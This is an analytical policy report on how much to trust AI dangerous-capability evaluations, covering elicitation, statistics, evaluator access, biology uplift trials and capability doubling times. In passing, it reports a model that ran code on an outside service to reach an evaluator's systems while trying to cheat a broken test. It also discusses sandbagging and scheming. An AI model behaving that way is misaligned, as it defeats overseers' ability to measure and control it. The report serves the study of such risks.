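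Evaluators can check whether a model failed for lack of tokens by reporting its scores at several token budgets. If the score has stopped rising as the budget grows, a failure is better evidence of a real limit. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the test shows only what the model can do within that budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covered seven models released up to February 2026, found no plateau in performance on two cyber ranges. McFadyen and colleagues later found a plateau for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability. But a plateau can also come from the set-up, for example because the model loses track of its earlier work. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest at which a failure is worth reporting.

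Better tools can raise a model's score even more than extra tokens can. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on a hacking benchmark's test of exploiting a common type of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart recount that within months another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it scored 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% was therefore far below what the model could do.

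The number of attempts a model gets, and the feedback it receives on them, can also change a result. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, scores rose on all five benchmarks where they tested this. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, extra submissions added 25 percentage points if the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it wasn't. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat, because a hacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, while a novice growing a virus may not know for weeks.

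Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the dangerous task. This can bring out abilities that prompting misses. An attacker may be able to do the same if the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. However, fine-tuning requires examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

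Finally, a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. If evaluators test the public version with its safeguards on and count refusals as failures, they are mostly measuring the safeguards. The result is useful when deciding on a release, but it stops being reassuring once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

### When the test itself may have failed

All these problems can be added to the worked example. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that evaluators ran the easy test so weakly that any model would have failed it. Otherwise the test works as before, and dangerous models fail it 5% of the time and harmless ones 50% of the time. The chances of failure are now:

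- dangerous model: 30% + (70% × 5%) = 33.5%
- harmless model: 30% + (70% × 50%) = 65%

The likelihood ratio is 0.52 instead of 0.1, so the easy test is now no better at ruling out danger than the hard one was. A failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%, rather than 1%. Even a 10% chance that the test is useless would leave that probability at about 3%.

Some tests are impossible to pass. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that it could not be solved. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. If the model had given up quietly, its score of zero would have looked like an ordinary failure. The reference model that Kaur recommends would expose this kind of mistake, because it would fail too.

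A model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. But AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence yet that models tried to underperform spontaneously, though they could sometimes do so when told to. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compares ten methods of catching deliberate underperformance.

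The example shows roughly how much sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability, should weaken the reassurance from a failed test. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of sandbagging and harmless models never do it, failing the easy test leaves a 5% probability of danger, the same as when there is a 30% chance that the test is useless. A smaller chance of sandbagging has the same effect because sandbagging makes only dangerous models fail more often, while a useless test makes harmless ones fail more often too. If the chance of sandbagging is 1%, the effect is negligible. Extra runs don't solve the problem, since a model that hides an ability once could do so 299 times. Being slightly less reassured by a failure seems about right on the 2025 evidence, but that evidence is a year old and doesn't cover the newest models.

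### Who ran the test, and with what access

Outside evaluators can remove some of these doubts if developers let them. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying in practice what that is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
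|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the model** | Send prompts and read outputs, including from versions without safety training or filters | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs | Also inspect and change its internal workings |
| **Information** | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | Also the company's test methods in detail | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
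| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suited to** | Minor updates, or models that pose low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Evaluators often get less than Level 1. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and basic prompts, which will reveal obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tests, adapt a scaffold to the model, or repeat runs that went wrong. So when a short black-box test finds nothing, officials should assume there is a fairly high chance that it would have found nothing in any model.

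Level 2 would help with both main weaknesses of a negative result. Fine-tuning improves elicitation, and seeing the probabilities the model gives to different answers lets evaluators estimate its success rate more precisely from fewer samples. Using these probabilities is easiest with short answers, and probably much less useful for an attack that takes thousands of steps.

Giving evaluators more access creates problems for developers. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or details that would help someone get past the safeguards. Supervising them takes staff time, and a longer test can delay a release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators test something different from what the public gets. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal protections can deal with most of these problems, and that companies could offer Level 2 now. There is less evidence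 for Level 3. White-box methods have worked well on models whose weights are public, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model.

Critics have long complained that developers' own reports often don't support their conclusions. They object that readers can't follow the argument, as well as that companies have an incentive not to find a threshold crossed. In 2025 OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and the company didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4 while reporting that the model generally did better than an earlier one on three cyber ranges, two of which the earlier model had already passed. Google DeepMind's cyber scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were low enough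 to make its conclusion believable, but the company didn't state its thresholds either.

Critics also suspect weak elicitation, meaning that testers didn't get the model to perform as well as it could. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its own test of AI research ability, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

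Developers have not answered these complaints point by point, but their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has taken a general position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessors can complement a company's own testing but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and sharing the exact methods could expose sensitive information. The Forum thinks a limited check may be enough for a model far below any threshold.

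Most of that is reasonable, and it explains why a company might withhold some information. But a report could still say which result would have led to the opposite conclusion, which would usually take a paragraph and reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum's own advice is also close to what the critics want. In its guidance on capability assessments, the Forum asks for proper elicitation, suitable baselines and an analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty. It also says that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, including errors in the original testing.

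By 2026 the leading companies had improved in some respects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI for its external testing and relatively broad risk assessment. Some organisations now also report their limits on tokens and attempts, though AISI found the practice was not yet consistent.

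The overall picture is still poor. The index's seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its panel may grade strictly. But critics were already making much the same point in 2025 as its recommendation that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. A reader in 2026 can more often find out how hard a leading company tried, but still may not learn what would have changed its conclusion.

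### What a claim of inability should contain

Google DeepMind's argument about covert harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good model for such a claim, and it also shows many of the things that can be missing from one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the company for publishing the argument and for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, which gives some idea of how much work a serious outside check takes.

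The reviewers found that basic terms were undefined. DeepMind had not said what counted as severe harm, so the reviewers had to use their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It was unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

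They also questioned whether the missing ability was necessary for harm. DeepMind argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. But no stealth was needed when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, or when a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Even conclusive evidence that a model lacks an ability is not reassuring if the harm can happen without it.

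Taking these points together with the statistics and the evidence on elicitation, a credible claim of inability would state:

- the harm in question, why it requires the ability tested, and the success rate that the test rules out
- the exact version of the model, the tools it had, and whether its safeguards were on
- how many tasks and trials the evaluators ran, how many succeeded, and how far the trials were independent
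- the token budget and number of attempts, and whether the score was still rising at the limit
- evidence that the test could be passed, such as a person or another model that had passed it
- who ran the test, for how long, and with what access
- what would make the claim invalid, and when the next test is due

Few published reports include all of this. A minister can still take some comfort from a failure without every item, but each missing item is a reason to take less.

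Claims that a model lacks an ability go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for evidence that is recent and reproducible, with complete coverage. DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would not reach the dangerous level either. The reviewers objected that the company was trying to build some of the underlying abilities, because they also make a product more useful. They wanted a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

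A claim that a model lacks a capability should expire when a new version of the model comes out, since a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved a cyber range that its predecessor had failed. A much better scaffold, a new fine-tuning service, or a fall in prices that lets attackers afford larger token budgets should also end the claim. If none of these happens, the claim might reasonably stand until the next scheduled test, as no fixed number of months would suit every claim.

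Models with public weights need a stricter standard. Barnett and Thiergart note that once weights have been published or leaked, attackers are on essentially the same footing as evaluators. They can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and keep trying for years. A developer that finds a mistake in its assessment of a hosted model can restrict access, but it can't take back weights that others have downloaded. Before publishing weights, a developer would have to show that the model is unlikely to become dangerous even with tools that don't exist yet, and today's tests are weak evidence of that.

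## From a capability to a risk of harm: the biological evidence

Even a perfectly reliable evaluation measures only what a model can do. Whether the model makes an epidemic more likely also depends on who has it, what those people lacked before, and what they still lack. Biology is a good test case because researchers have studied this question in several ways. They have given models written exams, compared novices working in a laboratory with and without AI, and asked experts how worrying each kind of result should be. So far, the exam results look much more alarming than the laboratory results.

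### How far an actor is from causing harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and equipment. A state weapons programme already has most of its rungs, a trained biologist has some, and a student with a grudge has few. A model can add rungs by explaining, planning or troubleshooting, but explaining uranium enrichment to an actor doesn't provide the centrifuges needed to do it.

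How much a model matters can therefore vary greatly from one actor to another. CSIS counts a capability as dangerous only if it eases a real constraint on a plausible path to harm. It recommends that evaluators name the actor, the bottleneck the model eases, and the human and physical obstacles that remain. It also recommends that they ask whether defenders would gain from the same capability.

Uplift measures the difference a model makes to one task. Marginal risk carries the comparison through to the harm. It is the extra risk that a model adds to what the same people could already do without it:

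marginal risk = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

The formula is a simplification, since a helpful model might also lead more people to try. The result also depends on the baseline used for "without it". If evaluators compare each new model only with the previous one, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

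The next table uses hypothetical numbers. It assumes that a model helps a lot with planning, a little with laboratory work, and not at all with anything else.

| | Workable plan | Materials | Laboratory work | Carrying out the attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 20% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Novice with AI | 80% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Expert without AI | 90% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 13.5% |
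| Expert with AI | 95% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 16.6% |

In this example, AI makes the novice eight times as likely to succeed and the expert only about 1.2 times as likely. But it raises the expert's chance of success by about 3 percentage points per attempt, compared with 0.7 for the novice. AI would therefore add more risk through novices than through experts only if novices made at least four or five times as many attempts. A report that gives uplift as a multiple, without the starting rate, can easily mislead readers. A novice who cannot get the materials has no chance of success with or without AI.

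### What the written tests show

Written tests mostly provide evidence about the first column, planning. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions matched to each virologist's specialty. One of the researchers behind the later laboratory trial recalls this result in an essay on policy lessons (METR, 2026).

The gap has since become very large. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives the newest OpenAI model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for experts. The model did equally well on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, so flaws in the original questions probably don't explain the score. SecureBio tested the model with its biological filters off and left out questions it refused. The scores therefore reflect what the model knows, which is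 more than an ordinary user can get out of it.

We can learn little from these scores about how GPT-6.2 Astra differs from other recent models. It scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, and it did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw mixed changes rather than a large improvement. When models already score nearly three times as high as experts, another three points shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk very much.

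Novices can use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind AI chatbots) to gain some of this knowledge, at least for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. Those with LLMs had about four times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group. The two groups did about equally well on only one test, which required long written answers on virology. CSIS also describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for producing a virus. CSIS notes that participants only had to write the procedure, not carry it out.

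### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on the third column, laboratory work, comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

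The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about six weeks in, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off. Participants got safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in the science. They had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

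Participants attempted five tasks. Three "core" tasks used a harmless virus and represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
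| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, four participants with AI and five with only the internet completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that interval is consistent with a rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The paper acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

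The trial had limited power to detect an effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers chose its size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of no significant difference is therefore poor evidence against a doubling.

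The counts themselves are somewhat better evidence. An official who had thought AI equally likely to triple the odds of success or to make no difference should now put the chance of a tripling at about 14%. If the alternatives had been a doubling and no difference, the chance of a doubling would fall only to about 30%.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few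 people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than either no benefit or a large one.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and preregistration and blind assessment leave a sponsor little room to bias the result.

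The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and wouldn't have to stop studying after a four-hour session. The most recent model in the trial is now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models.

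### What experts said they would conclude

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what test results would mean before anyone had them. The median expert's yearly risk estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model achieved a top virology score. A separate group of 22 top general forecasters gave similar answers. Asking in advance is useful because people find it harder to explain away a worrying result once they have committed to an interpretation of it.

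The institute also asked how much safeguards would help. In the scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, two sets of safeguards cut the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. The first set would keep the weights of frontier models private and make the models resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The second would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

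The 0.4% estimate is encouraging, but it assumes protections that don't fully exist, and governments can't rely on it until they do. Some developers publish their models' weights. The American government issued a framework for screening DNA orders in 2023, but CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 is still unfinished.

It's also doubtful that experts updated as they had said they would. When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel, in August 2025 or later, OpenAI's o3 had already met the condition on the virology test, yet the panel's median estimate was again 0.3%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because they involved different people and slightly different definitions of the harm. Some respondents may also not have known o3's score, or may have expected better safeguards. But some experts in the first study may have overstated how much a test score would change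 their estimates.

Experts also predicted the results of the laboratory trial poorly, which is a reason for caution about their other estimates. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while forecasters with good track records but no special knowledge of biology predicted 8% and 16%. The 15 people who predicted the trial best put the risk of an outbreak lower than the full panel did, at 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after. But that group is small, and predicting a trial takes a different skill from predicting a rare disaster. Nobody can check estimates like 0.3% against experience in any reasonable time. The panel's definition also covered accidental releases from laboratories, so part of the 0.3% is unrelated to attackers who use AI.

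The second survey did give officials forecasts to compare with the results of a future trial. Respondents expected that if Active Site repeated the study in 2026, about 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of outbreak risk if half succeeded was 1.3%. A result of 25% or 50% would therefore surprise nearly everyone on the panel, and a minister could ask the same people whether they stood by their earlier answers.

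Another approach is to build the risk estimate step by step, as in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers reached similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

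The Active Site trial's result is only just consistent with an increase of 10 percentage points, since the top of its interval is about 17% and the baseline is 6.6%. But the trial supplied the materials and used a virus that is simpler to build than influenza, so it is somewhat stronger evidence against GovAI's scenario than the interval alone suggests, at least for models from mid-2025.

### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

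One explanation is that the trial measured what actually holds novices back and the written tests didn't. Experts write the test questions in technical language and pick out the relevant facts in advance. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, what to ask, or whether the answer is any good. Hong and colleagues found several signs of this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

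The other explanation is that the trial measured old models in the hands of inexperienced users. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely at a computer, where AI should have helped most.

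The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt at this task. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had gone wrong before the practical work began, and the models had often given incorrect advice. The original records had suggested that most people failed for lack of practical skill, because 56 had requested the right materials and only 12 of them, about one in five, succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested a whole range of materials that happened to include the right ones.

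This is good evidence that the models' mistakes held people back. It doesn't show that 41% of all participants would have succeeded with better advice, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Most of those 29 still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. That seems likely, though better advice on one step may not greatly increase the number of people who finish every step.

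Some biologists think the practical barrier was never very high. The debate is usually about "tacit knowledge", know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term groups together very different skills. People can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to run a procedure and spot common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they point to the thousands of high-school students who enter a biological engineering competition every year.

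Those students have teachers, and an attacker working alone would not have them. But the trial supports part of the argument, since more than half of the internet group grew human cells without a teacher or AI, far more than the researchers had expected. It also supports the other side, because few people completed all three core tasks.

If Jia and colleagues are right, AI's marginal risk could be either lower or higher than it seemed. A low practical barrier means that some people could already succeed without AI, so the baseline risk is higher and AI adds less to it. But it also means that a lack of knowledge and planning holds the remaining people back, and models are best at supplying those.

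### What each explanation implies for policy

If practical skill is the bottleneck, a high score on a written test alone should rarely trigger expensive measures. Governments would do better to protect the physical barriers, above all by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and to watch for signs that novices are starting to complete laboratory work. They should also worry more about people who already have the skill. CSIS describes research from 2026 in which scientists used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they tested worked. A novice could not have done this, because it took expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work. The novice trial did not measure how much AI would help a team like that.

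If the problem was old models and inexperienced users, the trial has become less reassuring since the summer of 2025. Officials should then treat its result as closer to a minimum than a best estimate, and shouldn't wait for another trial before asking for safeguards. METR gives a practical reason not to wait. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only when a trial finds large uplift will be late. Starting early also gives the company time to reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that the filters block. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025, a month before the trial began.

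Both explanations are probably partly true of the 2025 models. For the models of late 2026, the second explanation looks stronger, because the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found are the kind that better models correct, though how much stronger is a guess. Some measures make sense under either explanation. DNA screening makes an attack harder whether the attacker's plan came from a textbook or a chatbot, and another trial would narrow the disagreement more than another written test.

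A trial is not especially expensive. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people to run a trial is harder. Active Site's took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models in that time. METR's essay therefore proposes running a trial roughly every six months, covering several models at once, to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are reliable. This would work only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release.

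Trials with experts will be harder still, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to produce something new. Developers are meanwhile trying cheaper substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance, in an imagined facility with advanced equipment. If a model could do this in a real laboratory, a novice's clumsiness would matter much less, which would weaken the main reassurance from the 2025 trial. But OpenAI has not yet decided what level of success would be worrying, so officials have no agreed way to use the result to update their estimate of the risk.

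## How evidence builds up across tests and releases

By December 2026, an official judging GPT-6.2 Astra could look at a cyber range, several biology exams and a simulated laboratory project, as well as years of results from earlier models. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the first result become the starting odds for the second, so the likelihood ratios multiply. This works only if the tests err independently. A harmless model that passes one test by mistake must be no more likely than other harmless models to pass the next one, and the same must hold for dangerous models that fail.

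### Several tests of one model

Suppose evaluators give a model five quizzes, each as accurate as the easy test in the earlier example. Dangerous models pass each quiz 95% of the time and harmless ones 50%, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Multiplying five of these ratios gives about 25, which would make five easy quizzes as informative as the hard, realistic test.

Now suppose that some harmless models were trained on much more virology text than others. The 40% trained on more pass each quiz 95% of the time, and the other 60% pass 20% of the time. The average pass rate is still 50%, so each quiz on its own is as accurate as before. But a model from the first group that passes the first quiz will probably pass the other four too, so about 31% of harmless models now pass all five, instead of 3%.

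| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| One quiz passed | 1.9 | about 17% |
| Five quizzes passed, wrongly treated as independent | 25 | about 73% |
| Five quizzes passed, allowing for well-read harmless models | 2.5 | about 22% |
| One quiz and one different kind of test passed | 3.6 | about 29% |

The different kind of test in the last row might be an agent task. It is no more accurate than a quiz, but when harmless models pass it, they do so for reasons unrelated to why they pass quizzes. Passing two different kinds of test is therefore stronger evidence than passing five similar quizzes.

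To judge whether two tests are independent, officials can ask what would let a harmless model pass each one. If the answer is the same for both, such as leaked questions or a generous grader, the second pass adds little evidence. Two good tests of the same ability should usually agree about which models are capable, so agreement alone doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.

This problem is common in METR's software tests. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the assumption that results are independent "certainly wrong". METR partly corrects for this by giving large families less weight, so that nine related tasks count as about three. Repeating a task also adds little evidence. On tasks that take a person between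 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Failures can share a cause too. Suppose the evaluators used the same set-up for all five quizzes and, as in the earlier example, there is a 30% chance that it was so weak that any model would have failed. One failed quiz would lower officials' belief that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%, but five failed quizzes would lower it only to about 7%. In a working set-up, about 80% of harmless models would pass at least one of the five, so failing every quiz suggests that the set-up was broken.

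### Time horizons and doubling times

Time horizons turn scores on many tasks into a single number that officials can follow from one model to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

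log odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the model to succeed more reliably. Both horizons measure task length by the time a person would need, and the model usually takes several times less.

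AISI applies the same idea to hacking in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which means the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. The doubling time is how long that curve takes to double.

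In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking capabilities were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

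For software tasks, METR (2026) says its original data showed a doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Using METR's results since late 2024, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR released a longer and harder set of tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

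### How much warning a trend gives

If today's time horizon is 30 minutes and a capability needs one of eight hours, which is 16 times as long, the horizon must double four times. The lead time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time until four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | about 23 months |
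| Hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 19 months |
| Software, late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4.2 months | about 17 months |
| Software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 14 months |

A law that takes two years to pass and bring into force would be eight months early at the rate estimated in November and five months late at AISI's revised rate. So officials who planned around the November estimate should have revisited those plans in February, even if no test had yet found the capability they were worried about.

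The revised rate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so four doublings would take 16 to 20 months.

It is harder to know where the trend stands today. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If AISI's data had an error that large, a capability that seemed 19 months away could be 13 to 24 months away.

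The token limit matters even more. AISI keeps it low to compare models and to prevent scores from all reaching 100%. With the larger budgets described earlier, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks was about seven times as long, which is nearly three doublings. A capability four doublings away on AISI's chart might therefore be less than six months away for an attacker who pays for the extra tokens.

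These estimates are for the best model, which most attackers can't use freely. They may have to wait for a model with public weights to catch up. Based on models released between January and September 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking. The gap was narrower when it later tested two newer open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Governments can use the delay to help companies fix their systems, but they shouldn't count on having as long as before.

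Forecasts based on these trends have sometimes been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only about a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given less than 20 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's latest estimate, about a working week, is near the top of Cotra's range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

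### Telling a jump from a faster trend

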